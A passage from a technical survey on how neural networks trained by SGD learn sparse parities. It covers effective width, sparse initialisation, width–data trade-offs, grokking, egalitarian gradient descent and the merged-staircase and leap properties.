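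The neurons' gradients together contain more information than any one of them alone. With ±1 weights, the sign of the gradient on a hidden weight depends on the signs of the neuron's other k − 1 hidden weights. A learner could guess which k − 1 switches those weights belong to, flip the sign of each neuron's gradient according to its weights on them, and average over all the neurons. If the guess is right, the signals add up while the sampling errors largely cancel, so r neurons give about the same precision as one neuron with r times as many examples. For 51 switches and k = 4, a thousand neurons would reduce the number of examples at which signal equals noise from 380,000 to about 380. But the learner would have to try all 20,825 guesses, which takes more arithmetic than training one neuron on the larger dataset. SGD does not combine gradients this way, since it moves each neuron along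 its own gradient.

Results on other targets are similar. Arnaboldi, Krzakala and colleagues (2023), in *Escaping mediocrity*, studied a class of targets for which SGD starts in a region with many flat directions and needs about n log n examples. They model the escape from that region as a random process in a few dimensions and calculate how long it takes. Extra width speeds up learning on these targets only by a constant factor.

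*Understanding How Over-Parametrization Leads to Acceleration* (2020) reports a result more favourable to width. It trained networks of 1, 3 and 10 neurons to imitate a single target neuron. Gradient descent made little progress at first and then converged quickly, and the wider networks left the slow stage sooner. This is compatible with a plateau at larger widths, because the experiment stopped at ten neurons, and the parity networks may also have still been benefiting from added width at that size.

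The networks with the activation $z^k$ are an exception on parities, since their error fell faster as the width increased from 10 to 100 to 1,000. That range is too narrow to show whether the gain also levels off.

### Counting different neurons

If wide networks contain many similar neurons, effective width should describe them better than the number of neurons does. To define effective width, Singh and colleagues (2026 preprint) treat each neuron's activity as a function of the input, $z_j(x)=\sigma(w_j\cdot x)$. A neuron whose activity is a weighted sum of two others adds nothing, because the output layer could already form that sum from the other two.

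The effective width at resolution δ is the smallest number of dimensions that captures every neuron's activity to within δ:

$$R(\delta)=\min\{\dim V:\ \text{every } z_j \text{ is within } \delta \text{ of } V\},$$

where V ranges over linear spaces of functions. Mathematicians know the underlying quantity as the Kolmogorov width. Singh and colleagues measure the distance between two functions by the total weight it takes to write their difference as a combination of neurons of the same type. R is never larger than the number of neurons, and it falls as δ grows, because a coarser resolution ignores small differences.

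Their lower bound links R to the gradient. The gradient entry for weight i of a neuron depends on the correlation between the label and $x_i\,\sigma'(w\cdot x)$, so the same weights determine both the activities and the queries. Suppose first that no weight is negative. If we differentiate σ(w·x) with respect to each input and add up the results, we get σ′(w·x) times the sum of the weights. An R-dimensional space that approximates the activities therefore gives an R-dimensional space that approximates the slopes σ′. Multiplying by each of the n inputs yields at most nR dimensions, which cover nearly all the queries. By the budget argument behind the statistical-query bound, each dimension can expose roughly 1/τ² parities, so the network can expose every candidate only if

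$$\frac{nR}{\tau^2}\gtrsim\binom nk,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad R\gtrsim n^{k-1}\tau^2$$

for fixed k. The argument works only at a fine resolution, with δ at most of order τ²/√n.

When a neuron has weights of both signs, their sum can be zero, and this proof fails. The general proof differentiates with respect to each input separately, which loses another factor of n and weakens the bound to $n^{k-2}\tau^2$. For parities, Singh and colleagues recover this factor by replacing each weight with its absolute value before measuring the effective width. They call the result the unsigned effective width. The replacement works because flipping the sign of one weight can change the sign of a neuron's correlation with a parity but not its size.

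Neurons with ±1 starting weights and equal biases are identical if we ignore the signs of the weights, so their unsigned effective width is 1 however many there are. The bound then requires a tolerance of about $n^{-(k-1)/2}$, or about $n^{k-1}$ examples, just as for a single neuron.

The bound assumes an adversarial oracle, which can hide a weak signal in every neuron at once. Errors from real batches are random, so a learner that flipped and averaged the gradients as described above could do better than the bound allows. Singh and colleagues conjecture that the unsigned measure is the relevant one for ordinary training, because exploiting patterns of signs may require finely tuned networks and a special way of decoding the gradients. The factor of n between their two bounds remains unexplained.

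### Neurons connected to a few inputs

A network can have high effective width if its neurons depend on different inputs. Singh and colleagues use neurons with equal weights on a pool of s inputs and zero weights on the rest:

$$z_U(x)=\tanh\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt s}\sum_{i\in U}x_i-b\Big),$$

where U is the pool and b is a constant chosen so that the signal does not vanish. The slope of this neuron has a correlation of order $s^{-(k-1)/2}$ with any parity of k − 1 inputs in its pool. A neuron connected to all n inputs has only $n^{-(k-1)/2}$. Smaller pools give stronger signals, so the learner needs fewer examples, about $s^{k-1}$.

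But a neuron with a small pool detects a hidden switch only if its pool contains the other k − 1 hidden switches. So the network needs enough neurons that every group of k − 1 switches lies inside at least one pool. About $(n/s)^{k-1}\log n$ neurons are enough.

With n = 50 and k = 3, we can divide the switches into ten blocks of five and form a pool from each pair of blocks, which gives 45 pools of ten switches. Any two switches share at least one pool. If the hidden set is {1, 2, 3}, some neuron's pool contains switches 1 and 2, and that neuron's gradient on switch 3 is large even if its starting weight on switch 3 is zero. The signal is of order 1/10 instead of 1/50, so the number of examples needed falls from about 2,500 to about 100, ignoring constants.

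The pools can be drawn at random instead of designed this carefully. Singh and colleagues use random draws to prove that a suitable set of pools exists. By the same calculation, about 200 random pools of ten have a fair chance of covering every pair among 50 switches.

The table shows the exchange for n = 50 and k = 3, without constants and logarithms.

| Inputs per neuron | Neurons | Examples |
|---|---|---|
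| 50 | 1 | 2,500 |
| 25 | 4 | 625 |
| 10 | 25 | 100 |
| 5 | 100 | 25 |

The product of neurons and examples is 2,500 in every row. This matches the lower bound, so up to logarithmic factors the critical unsigned effective width is $n^{k-1}\tau^2$. The total arithmetic stays the same, so more neurons help only if they can run in parallel or if examples are scarce.

The learner in this proof measures all the gradients once instead of training with SGD. It marks a switch as hidden if any neuron's gradient on it is close to the expected large value, so it must be given k and the size of that value in advance. The proof shows that a wide network's gradients can reveal the hidden set from few examples, but not whether ordinary SGD updates would use them.

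### From precision to time

The results so far relate width to precision, not to the number of steps. In the formal model, training for longer does not help a network below the critical width. To bring time in, Singh and colleagues assume that SGD accumulates information over its run, and they set τ² to 1/N after N fresh examples. Putting this into the critical width gives

$$R\gtrsim\frac{n^{k-1}}{N}\qquad\text{or}\qquad N\,R\gtrsim n^{k-1}.$$

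If every step adds about the same amount of fresh information, N is proportional to the number of steps T, and

$$T\times R\gtrsim n^{k-1}.$$

The paper calls this the width–time frontier. When the effective width changes during training, the paper replaces the product of effective width and number of steps with the cumulative effective width, which is the sum of the effective widths at all steps.

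Singh and colleagues present this step as a modelling assumption. It would be exact only if the weights stayed fixed while the examples came in, so it is most plausible early in training, when the signal is weak and the weights change slowly. They add that SGD with a constant learning rate may use a weak signal less efficiently than an explicit average would. SGD may need a decaying learning rate, averaged weights or larger batches to come near the frontier.

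The frontier also sets only a minimum training time. A run with low effective width cannot finish quickly, but high effective width does not guarantee a fast run. Barak and colleagues' plateau is therefore consistent with the frontier.

### Tests on small parities

Singh and colleagues tested the prediction on three-bit parities with 5, 7, 9 and 11 inputs. They varied the scale of the starting weights. For each setting, they trained on several hidden sets and from several starting points, and took the lowest test accuracy because the theory concerns the worst case.

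They had expected that effective width might rise during training and fall again as the network settled on its simple final solution. Some successful runs did not show this pattern, and networks with small starting weights showed little or no rise. Cumulative effective width tracked accuracy more closely and depended less on the scale of the starting weights. Its predicted minimum for k = 3 grows like n², and when they divided the cumulative width by n², the curves for the four input sizes roughly coincided.

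These sizes are too small to establish the exponent. From 5 to 11 input bits, $n^2$ grows by a factor of 4.8, while $n^{2.5}$ and $n^2\log n$ both grow by a factor of about 7.2. An approximate match between four curves isn't enough to distinguish these growth rates reliably. The smallest problems are also hardly sparse. With five input bits, there are only ten candidate sets and 32 possible inputs, so a network can solve the problem by memorising all 32.

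The way they estimated effective width also weakens the test. An exact calculation would search over all linear spaces of functions, which is generally infeasible. They used only spaces built from parities, so their estimate is an upper bound and may be well above the true value. The theory predicts a minimum for the true value. An estimate below that minimum would count against the theory, but one above it does not confirm the theory, since the true value might still be below.

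Another test used ten inputs and varied the starting scale and the weight decay. The time to reach high training accuracy was roughly inversely proportional to the average effective width, as the frontier predicts for the fastest runs. But the starting scale also affects the size of the gradients, so it could change the training time for reasons unrelated to diversity. Varying the connections between inputs and neurons at a fixed scale would be a cleaner test.

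The time to reach high test accuracy, by contrast, fell and then rose as effective width increased, so the curve of the fastest runs was roughly U-shaped. Runs with stronger weight decay stayed closest to that curve. Singh and colleagues suspect that a network with many different features can fit the training examples by adjusting only its output layer. The error would then shrink before the hidden layer had found the relevant switches, and so would the signal that changes the hidden weights. They expect this to begin when the effective width is about as large as the number of examples.

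With fresh examples at every step, a network cannot fit its training data without also predicting new data, so a large gap between the two times is a sign that training reused examples. The U-shape is therefore weak evidence about the online case. The preprint does not give the number of neurons, the optimiser or the size of the training set for these runs, so it is hard to tell how much the curve depends on them.

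### When width could still save steps

The plateau and the frontier are compatible if the extra neurons in Barak and colleagues' networks were too similar to one another. With ±1 starting weights, they were too similar by definition, since the unsigned effective width stays at 1. The width experiment probably used starting weights that also varied in size, which makes the conclusion less certain. Each neuron still started with weights on all the inputs, so hardly any would have had a signal much stronger than the majority function's. But Barak and colleagues did not measure effective width, so this explanation is an inference.

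If this is right, adding neurons of the usual kind to a network of a few hundred or a few thousand should save very few steps, while neurons with different small pools could keep saving steps until there are about $n^{k-1}$ of them. For $n = 50$ inputs, that is around 2,500 neurons when $k = 3$ and 125,000 when $k = 4$. For larger hidden sets, no practical network would come close to having enough neurons to learn in a few steps.

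The existing convergence theorems for SGD do not show that wider networks need fewer steps. Barak and colleagues' bound on the number of steps for ReLU networks grows like r² in the width r. This probably reflects the proof technique more than actual training, since the experiments show no such slowdown. In Kou and colleagues' theorem, neurons beyond the required width do not reduce the number of steps. Both theorems assume that every input weight is initialized to ±1, which is the case where extra neurons add the least diversity.

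## When can a wider network make do with less data?

A wider network can learn a sparse parity from fewer examples if its extra neurons start with weights on different small groups of inputs. This matters most when the dataset is fixed. If SGD gets fresh examples at every step, the sampling errors keep averaging out, so a weak signal only slows training. But with a fixed set of m examples, each entry of the average gradient at the starting weights stays off by about 1/√m, however many times SGD goes through the data. For a parity of k = 4 out of 51 inputs, a neuron connected to every input needs about 380,000 examples for this error to shrink to the size of its signal. With 10,000 examples, the error is about six times the signal.

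Some rare starting weights give a much stronger signal, and a wider network is more likely to have at least one neuron with them.

### Lucky neurons

Edelman and colleagues study a sparse initialisation, in which each neuron starts with a weight of 1 on s randomly chosen inputs and 0 on the rest. These s inputs form the neuron's pool, as in Singh and colleagues' work in the previous section. Training can change every weight, including those that start at zero.

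If a neuron's pool happens to contain the whole hidden set, then by the same reasoning, about $s^{k-1}$ examples are enough to pick out the hidden switches, compared with about $n^{k-1}$ for a neuron connected to every input. The average gradient on the other inputs in the pool is smaller than on the hidden switches by a factor of at least $s/(4k)$, and it is exactly zero outside the pool.

The next table gives exact values for a parity of four switches among 100, with odd pool sizes to avoid ties.

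| Inputs in the pool | Chance that it contains all four hidden switches | Gradient on a hidden switch | Examples for signal to equal noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 96% | 0.0004 | 2.9 million |
| 51 | 1 in 16 | 0.0011 | 380,000 |
| 25 | 1 in 310 | 0.0035 | 41,000 |
| 11 | 1 in 12,000 | 0.014 | 2,700 |

A network of 16 neurons, each with a pool of 51 inputs, probably has at least one neuron whose pool contains every input in the parity. With pools of 11, the network needs about 12,000 neurons for the same chance, but such a neuron needs only 1/140 as many examples.

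Most neurons in such a network are useless at first. If two or more hidden switches lie outside a neuron's pool, the average gradient is zero on every weight, because the missing switches are equally likely to be on or off and don't affect the neuron's activity. If exactly one is missing, the average gradient is zero except on the weight for that switch, where it is as large as in a lucky neuron. Neurons missing exactly one switch are much more common than lucky ones. With pools of 11 inputs, about one neuron in 270 has exactly three of the four hidden switches.

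### The exchange rate between neurons and examples

Edelman and colleagues' Theorem 4 turns this into a guarantee for a whole training run on a fixed dataset. It covers a two-layer ReLU network trained by full-batch gradient descent with the hinge loss, for even k and odd s. The width and the number of examples must be

$$r=c_2\left(\frac ns\right)^{k},\qquad m\ge c_3\left(\frac sk\right)^{k-1}n^2\log n ,$$

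where $c_2$ and $c_3$ depend only on k. With probability at least 99%, the average loss on new data then falls to ε after a number of steps of order 1/ε², which does not depend on n. The pool size s must itself be at least of order 1/ε².

In the proof, the first training step identifies the hidden set. Neurons start in identical pairs with opposite output weights, so the network initially outputs zero and the slope of the loss with respect to that output is −y. Weight decay in this step erases the starting weights, leaving each neuron with a multiple of its first gradient. Lucky neurons then have weights of 1/(2k) on the hidden bits and at most 2/s on the rest of their pool, so they respond almost entirely to the sum of the hidden bits. Because their biases differ, they bend at different values of that sum, and the output layer can combine them to fit the parity's zigzag.

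The other neurons, including the near misses, have at most one sizeable weight left. Their negative biases are large enough to keep their output at zero on every input. The remaining steps train only the output layer, which is a convex problem with no poor local minima, so gradient descent solves it without a long plateau.

The factor n² in the number of examples comes from the errors on irrelevant inputs. The proof allows for the errors in all n weights of a neuron adding up in the worst possible way, so each error has to be n times smaller, which takes n² times as much data. Edelman and colleagues note that setting small gradient entries to zero would remove this factor. Kou and colleagues do this in their sign-based variant of SGD.

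Here is what the formulas give for n = 100 and k = 4, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Pool size s | Width | Examples | Width × examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16 | 20 million | 0.3 billion |
| 25 | 256 | 2.4 million | 0.6 billion |
| 10 | 10,000 | 160,000 | 1.6 billion |

Going from pools of 50 to pools of 10 cuts the data by a factor of 125 and multiplies the width by 625, so the product of the two rises fivefold. In general the product is

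$$\left(\frac ns\right)^{k}\left(\frac sk\right)^{k-1}n^2=\frac{n^{k+2}}{k^{k-1}\,s},$$

which grows as the pools shrink. Saving data this way increases the total arithmetic.

Theorem 4 needs about n/s times as many neurons as Singh and colleagues' method because it requires a pool to contain all k hidden switches, although the strength of the signal depends on only k − 1 of them. Singh and colleagues use the neurons whose pools contain k − 1, which Theorem 4 silences, and the product of neurons and examples stays constant in their method. But they only show how to read the hidden set from the gradients, whereas Theorem 4 gives a network that predicts the labels.

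The formulas describe scaling and are poor guides to the size of an actual dataset. For pools of 50, they give a number of examples five times the number of candidate sets, which is 3.9 million, while exhaustive search would need only a few dozen examples. The proof also assumes that s is greater than 4k, which is 16 here, so the theorem doesn't cover the row for pools of 10. If s is a fixed fraction of n, the width doesn't depend on n and the number of examples grows like $n^{k+1}$, as in Barak and colleagues' theorem for ReLU networks. If s stays fixed as n grows, about n² log n examples are enough, but the width grows like $n^k$.

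### Starting with part of the answer

Edelman and colleagues' Theorem 5 covers pools smaller than the hidden set, for even k and even s. A neuron is then lucky if every input in its pool is a hidden switch, for instance if it starts on two of the four. The other n − s weights start at a tiny positive value. If they started at zero, the average gradient would vanish, because at least two hidden switches lie outside the pool.

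The tiny weights matter only when the s pool inputs cancel. The neuron is then active if most of the remaining inputs are at +1, so on those occasions it acts as a majority function of n − s inputs. Its gradient on a hidden switch outside the pool is

$$\tfrac12\;\widehat{\mathrm{Half}}_s(s)\;\widehat{\mathrm{Maj}}_{n-s}(k-s-1).$$

$\widehat{\mathrm{Half}}_s(s)$ is the correlation between a tie in the pool and the parity of the pool, and it doesn't depend on n. $\widehat{\mathrm{Maj}}_{n-s}(k-s-1)$ is a Fourier coefficient of majority of order k − s − 1, where a neuron connected to all the inputs would have order k − 1. The neuron in effect faces a parity of only k − s switches. The theorem's requirements are

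$$r\approx\left(\frac nk\right)^{s},\qquad m\approx\left(\frac nk\right)^{k-s-1}.$$

The product of width and examples is $(n/k)^{k-1}$ for every s, so here widening the network reduces the number of examples in proportion. For n = 100, k = 4 and s = 2, the formulas give a width of 625 and 25 examples. The constants matter a great deal at this size. Six of the 4,950 possible pairs lie inside the hidden set, so about one neuron in 825 is lucky. A lucky neuron's gradient on each missing switch is about 0.02, which matches the sampling error at about 1,200 examples. By these figures, a lucky pair is more common than a lucky pool of 11 and needs fewer examples.

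The guarantee in Theorem 5 is much weaker than the one in Theorem 4. It covers a single step of gradient descent, with small gradient entries set to zero. After that step, the network contains a small subnetwork whose correlation with the parity is at least about one half. The other neurons remain and have large initial weights on the wrong inputs. A full proof would have to show that weight decay clears these neurons away without also clearing the subnetwork. Edelman and colleagues conjecture that it does, because their experiments with sparse initialization succeed.

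Neither theorem covers pools about the same size as the hidden set. If k is known and each pool has exactly k inputs, a network with somewhat more than $n^k$ neurons would very likely contain the correct set from the start, so training would only have to select it. Edelman and colleagues believe a suitable training scheme could do this with few examples, but they leave the proof for later work.

### Two hundred thousand training runs

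The theorems use convenient training schedules, so Edelman and colleagues also ran ordinary SGD about 200,000 times. They trained two-layer ReLU networks on parities of three and four bits, with 50 to 300 inputs, widths from 10 to 100,000, and either fresh data or datasets of 100 to a million examples. For each combination, they compared PyTorch's standard starting weights with sparse ones that were nonzero on only two inputs per neuron, doing 50 runs of each.

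Each run trained for at most 100,000 steps with a batch size of 32, a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.01. A run succeeded if its error on 10,000 new examples fell to 10% or less. A full-length run passes over a dataset of 100 examples 32,000 times but over a dataset of a million only about three times, so training on the largest datasets is close to online training.

Edelman and colleagues plot their results by width and dataset size and find what they call a success frontier. SGD fails on a narrow network below a certain dataset size, but a wider network can succeed there. At some dataset sizes, the success rate rises from 0% to 100% as the width increases. Networks can learn with far fewer than $n^k$ examples. In one setting with 100 inputs, k = 4 and 2,000 examples, nearly all of the 50 runs succeeded. With 2,000 examples, a kernel method could remove only about 0.05% of the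 squared error on average, because there are 3.9 million candidate sets. The networks that succeeded must have changed their features to suit the hidden set.

Extra width never clearly hurt. The few drops in success rate, such as from 98% to 96%, are small enough to be chance. Wider networks also needed fewer steps, whereas in the online experiments of the previous section, extra width stopped reducing the number of steps after a point. Both results make sense if width mainly provides lucky neurons. With fresh data, an ordinary neuron still learns the parity after enough steps, but on a small fixed dataset it may never do so.

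The finding also goes against the traditional worry in statistics that a model with more parameters will fit the quirks of a small dataset and do worse on new data. The widest networks generalised best, even though they had far more weights than examples.

Sparse starting weights further raised the success rate and reduced the data and training steps needed. With standard starting weights, training failed at the larger input sizes, but sparse ones made many of those problems learnable. Edelman and colleagues then tried the same recipe on real tabular data, with some success. In smaller searches, two inputs per neuron worked best for networks of at least 1,000 neurons, though the researchers say they do not fully understand why.

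For k = 3, a short calculation suggests why a wider network can need less data. Some neurons start connected to two of the three hidden switches. If such a neuron has a small positive bias, it is active unless both switches are at −1. If the bias is small and negative, it is active only when both are at +1. In both cases, its gradient on the third hidden switch is a quarter of its output weight, whatever the number of inputs. A few hundred examples are enough to distinguish a gradient that large from the random errors in a network of 10,000 neurons. With 200 inputs, about one neuron in 6,600 starts on such a pair, so a network of that width has a good chance of containing one.

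For k = 4, the average gradient from the same start is zero at first because two of the four relevant inputs are missing. The benefit must come later, perhaps after noise in SGD's updates has put small weights on the other inputs.

The grid of dataset sizes in these experiments is too coarse to measure how the smallest workable dataset grows with n, k or width, so it cannot test the exponents in the theorems. Edelman and colleagues also chose the learning rate, weight decay and batch size for one case (200 inputs, k = 3, width 10,000) and used the same values everywhere else. Some of the narrow networks that failed might succeed with better settings.

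### When more data makes training worse

At some widths, SGD succeeded on a small dataset, failed on a larger one and succeeded again on a much larger one. More data could also increase the number of steps. This happened less often, but still happened, with sparse starting weights, and the effect on training time disappeared in wider networks. Edelman and colleagues relate it to double descent, in which performance gets worse before it gets better as data or model size increases. They do not try to explain it, but in early tests the sizes at which it began and ended depended on the weight decay.

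One possible explanation is that a network with a small dataset can learn in two stages, first memorising the examples and then simplifying its solution. A somewhat larger dataset might be too big for a narrow network to memorise but too small for it to learn directly, as it can with fresh data. Wider networks can memorise more, so they would be less affected. The experiments do not test this guess.

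### Testing whether the winners were lucky from the start

If a few neurons do the learning because of their starting weights, then training only those neurons from the same weights should also work. Edelman and colleagues borrowed this kind of test from the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Frankle and Carbin proposed in 2018. According to that hypothesis, a large network contains small subnetworks whose starting weights happen to suit the task, and these could learn it if trained alone.

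Researchers trained a network of 100 neurons on fresh examples of a five-bit parity with 50 inputs, giving each neuron nonzero starting weights on two random inputs. After training, they kept only the five neurons with the largest weights, reset those to their original starting weights and trained them again on different random batches. The error started high, then fell quickly. When they instead gave five neurons new random starting weights, most runs did much worse.

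This is good evidence that the starting weights mattered, but it doesn't show that the neurons were lucky in the way the theorems describe. With 50 inputs and five hidden switches, only about one pair of inputs in 120 consists of two hidden switches. A network of 100 neurons should therefore have about one neuron that starts on two hidden switches and about 18 that start on exactly one, so at least some of the five winners probably started with one or none. The test also used fresh data, so it provides little evidence about whether lucky neurons reduce the number of examples needed.

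### Grokking

Training on a small dataset often produces a long delay between fitting the training examples and doing well on new ones. Researchers first reported this delay, called grokking, in 2022 on small arithmetic tasks. Barak and colleagues saw it on sparse parities when they limited the number of examples. In Edelman and colleagues' runs, the delay was longest when the dataset was barely large enough, and training then took many more steps. Training for longer can therefore reduce the amount of data needed, as can using a wider network.

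The plateau in online training differs from grokking in that training and test accuracy both stay at chance. In grokking, training accuracy is already perfect, so a hinge loss provides almost no gradient and something else has to change the weights.

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, looked inside networks during this delay. They trained a network with 1,000 ReLU neurons on 1,000 examples of a three-bit parity with 40 inputs. The hidden layer alone had 40,000 weights, so the network could easily fit the 1,000 labels without finding the hidden set. They used batches of 32, a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.01, and repeated the training five times. Training accuracy rose to 100% while accuracy on new examples stayed near chance. Much later, accuracy on new examples jumped to 100%.

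To find out which neurons produced the predictions, they removed neurons one by one, starting with those whose incoming weights were smallest, and stopped just before any prediction changed. They call the remaining neurons the active subnetwork. It was large during the memorising phase and shrank by orders of magnitude at the same moment as the test accuracy jumped. Its size can be computed from the training data alone, so in these runs they could detect the transition without new examples.

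The final active subnetwork had six neurons in three of the runs and eight in the other two. One way to compute a three-bit parity uses eight neurons, one for each setting of the three bits, and Merrill and colleagues found a variant with six. They suspect that the networks learn something of this kind, but their only evidence is the match in size. Three neurons and a constant are enough to compute the parity, so SGD did not find the smallest solution.

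Merrill and colleagues then followed the neurons of the final subnetwork back through training. For most of the delay, these neurons had weights of about the same total size as the rest. Shortly before the jump, their weights began to grow rapidly, while the weights of the other neurons slowly shrank. These few neurons could reproduce the full network's predictions only from the jump onward, and after it the remaining neurons together predicted worse than before. Merrill and colleagues describe this as competition between a dense subnetwork that fits the training set and a sparse one that generalises.

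Weight decay probably drives the change. In its usual form, their setting would shrink every weight by 0.1% per step, halving it in about 700 steps if nothing opposed it. As the weights shrink, some training examples fall below the margin that the hinge loss requires and produce a gradient again, which corrects them. A neuron that responds to the hidden switches helps on every example, while one that memorises helps on only a few, so the sparse subnetwork needs less weight to meet the margin. Varma and colleagues proposed a similar account in 2023, in which weight decay favours the solution that needs smaller weights.

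Merrill and colleagues' results held for a four-bit parity and for a weight decay ten times weaker. They think the growth of the selected neurons probably causes the jump in test accuracy, but the evidence is correlational because they did not test whether the jump disappears when that growth is prevented. Their test set had only 100 examples, which is enough to see a jump from 50% to 100% but not small gains during the delay.

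Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, held the weight norm fixed at chosen values while training networks to add two numbers modulo a prime. The networks generalised at every norm in the main range tested, but the delay before they did so grew exponentially with the norm. On sparse parity, as in modular addition, the norm at which networks generalised depended on the weight decay and hardly at all on the learning rate, but the exponential delay did not fully carry over. The paper also lists several studies in which networks generalise late without weight decay, or while their weights grow, so shrinking weights cannot be the whole explanation.

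Sparse parity has remained a common test case. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) uses it because the label depends on only a few of many input bits, which makes it easy to tell memorising from learning the rule. The paper looks for a compact internal representation that appears when the network generalises. The theory is less developed. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) derives the length of the delay before generalisation for a simplified model, and leaves networks that must learn their own features, such as ReLU networks learning sparse parity, as a next step.

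### Shortening the delay by rescaling the gradient

Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob (2025), in *Egalitarian Gradient Descent*, suggest that the delay arises because gradient descent moves quickly in some directions and very slowly in others. Their example is a linear model with two inputs, one of which has a very small variance ε. The model fits its training data quickly, but if the weight on the low-variance input starts large, gradient descent needs about 1/ε steps to shrink it. The test error stays high until then.

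Their remedy acts on the matrix G that holds the gradient for the hidden layer, with a row for each neuron and a column for each input. Any matrix is a sum of simple pieces, each with a direction and a strength, which mathematicians write as $G=USV^\top$. The strengths, called singular values, are the entries of S. Egalitarian gradient descent (EGD) sets all the nonzero ones to 1:

$$\tilde G=(GG^\top)^{-1/2}G=UV^\top .$$

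Every direction then moves at the same speed. They tested this on three parity problems, using two-layer ReLU networks and batches of 32, and measured how long each method took to reach 95% accuracy.

| Inputs and hidden bits | Width | Epochs, plain SGD | Epochs, EGD | Seconds, plain SGD | Seconds, EGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400, 2 | 50 | 7,873 | 109 | 409 | 28 |
| 100, 3 | 100 | 1,784 | 115 | 89 | 36 |
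| 50, 4 | 100 | 5,273 | 254 | 253 | 51 |

EGD needed 15 to 72 times fewer epochs. Training was only 2.5 to 14.5 times faster, because computing the singular values makes each epoch four to six times slower. Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob suggest switching back to plain SGD once accuracy on held-out data is high enough.

Versions that needed less computation were less reliable. An approximate method that keeps only the strongest 30 directions beat the exact one on the three-bit and four-bit problems, but took 424 epochs on the two-bit problem. Keeping 40 directions cut that to 42 epochs, but the method then never reached 95% on the four-bit problem. A simpler variant, which scales each column of G to the same length, also failed on the four-bit problem. The exact method doesn't require choosing how many directions to keep.

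Part of EGD's gain may come from larger steps rather than from equal speeds. The size of an EGD update depends only on the learning rate and the number of nonzero singular values, so it does not shrink with the gradient. Plain SGD slows down once the network fits its training set, which is when the delay begins. The paper lists one learning rate for each parity problem, and comparing EGD with plain SGD at several higher rates would help separate the two effects. The paper's theory covers only the linear example, and its listed settings omit the number of parity training examples, so the experiments do not show whether EGD also lets a network learn from less data.

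EGD computes its update from the gradient alone, so the statistical-query lower bound applies to it just as it does to plain SGD. However, the bound is too weak to matter on problems as small as those in the table.

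## Which other targets are as hard as a sparse parity?

A target is as hard as a sparse parity if no simpler part of it helps the learner identify the hidden inputs, so the learner has to find several of them at once. Most functions of a few bits are easier because they contain simpler parts that SGD can learn first, which makes the rest easier to find.

Any function of the hidden bits is a weighted sum of parities, and the weights are its Fourier coefficients. The majority vote of three hidden bits, for example, is

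$$\tfrac12\,(x_1+x_2+x_3-x_1x_2x_3).$$

The logical AND, which is +1 if all three bits are +1 and −1 otherwise, is

$$-\tfrac34+\tfrac14\,(x_1+x_2+x_3+x_1x_2+x_1x_3+x_2x_3+x_1x_2x_3).$$

Both have single-input terms, so a learner can find the hidden bits by testing the inputs one at a time. The parity $x_1x_2x_3$ has no such terms. Edelman and colleagues call sparse parity a maximally hard toy problem because the cost of learning a class of functions from averages depends on how many mutually uncorrelated functions the class contains, and all the k-sparse parities are uncorrelated with one another.

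### Learning one input at a time

*The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) compares the parity $x_1x_2x_3$ with the target $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$. Both depend on the same three bits, and a linear method on fixed features needs on the order of $n^3$ examples for either. About $n$ examples are enough for SGD to learn the sum, but not the parity.

We can see why from the gradient updates early in training, which change a neuron's weight on input i in proportion to the average of $y\,x_i\,\sigma'(w\cdot x)$, where σ′ is the slope of the activation. The table gives $y\,x_i$ for both targets.

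| Weight on input | Sum $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$ | Parity $x_1x_2x_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1+x_2+x_2x_3$ | $x_2x_3$ |
| 2 | $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_3$ | $x_1x_3$ |
| 3 | $x_1x_2+x_1x_3+x_1x_2x_3$ | $x_1x_2$ |

A product of inputs correlates with σ′ roughly in proportion to the product of the neuron's weights on those inputs. For the sum, the constant 1 pushes the weight on input 1 from the first step. Once that weight is large, the term $x_1$ pushes the weight on input 2, and then $x_1x_2$ pushes the weight on input 3. For the parity, the push on each weight depends on the other two weights, which are still tiny.

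A target has the merged-staircase property if its terms can be put in an order in which each one adds at most one new input. The function $x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_1x_2x_3x_4$ has the property, but $x_1+x_1x_2+x_3x_4$ does not, because $x_3x_4$ adds two new inputs. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz proved that SGD needs this property to learn a target from a number of examples proportional to n. Their proof covers wide two-layer networks with smooth activations whose hidden weights move freely and which are trained on fresh batches. It also assumes that the total training time (the number of steps times the learning rate) stays bounded as n grows.

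Some targets fail this test only narrowly. With $x_1+x_1x_2x_3$, the network learns input 1 and must then learn inputs 2 and 3 together. The weight on input 2 grows at a rate proportional to the weight on input 3, and vice versa, so if both start at zero, they stay at zero. In a real network they start at about 1/√n and grow exponentially, so they take time of order log n to become large. That exceeds any bounded training time as n grows, but it adds only a logarithmic factor to the cost.

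The property is also nearly sufficient, but some symmetric targets are exceptions. Swapping inputs 1 and 2 and also inputs 3 and 4 leaves $x_1+x_2+x_1x_3+x_2x_4$ unchanged, so weights that start at zero stay equal within each pair. The network's coefficient on $x_2x_3$ therefore always equals its coefficient on $x_1x_3$. In the target these coefficients are 0 and 1, so the best the network can do is ½ for both, and the same happens with $x_1x_4$ and $x_2x_4$. This leaves a squared error of at least 1, compared with 4 for a network that always outputs zero. Abbe and colleagues proved that randomly drawn coefficients avoid such cases with probability one.

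Their proof for general targets uses the activation $(1+z)^L$ with $L=2^{8P}$ for P hidden bits, so the degree is about 17 million for three bits. They also describe how to extend it to other smooth activations. For plain staircases such as $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$, they need only a smooth activation with nonzero derivatives at zero. In a simulation with 100 inputs and 100 neurons, SGD learned the terms of a four-step staircase in order of increasing degree.

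### Leap

The leap, which Abbe and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures how far a target is from a staircase. Let $S_1,\dots,S_m$ be the sets of inputs in the target's terms. The leap is the largest number of new inputs that any term adds, when the terms come in the most favourable order:

$$\text{Leap}=\min_{\text{orderings}}\ \max_i\ \big|\,S_i\setminus(S_1\cup\dots\cup S_{i-1})\,\big| .$$

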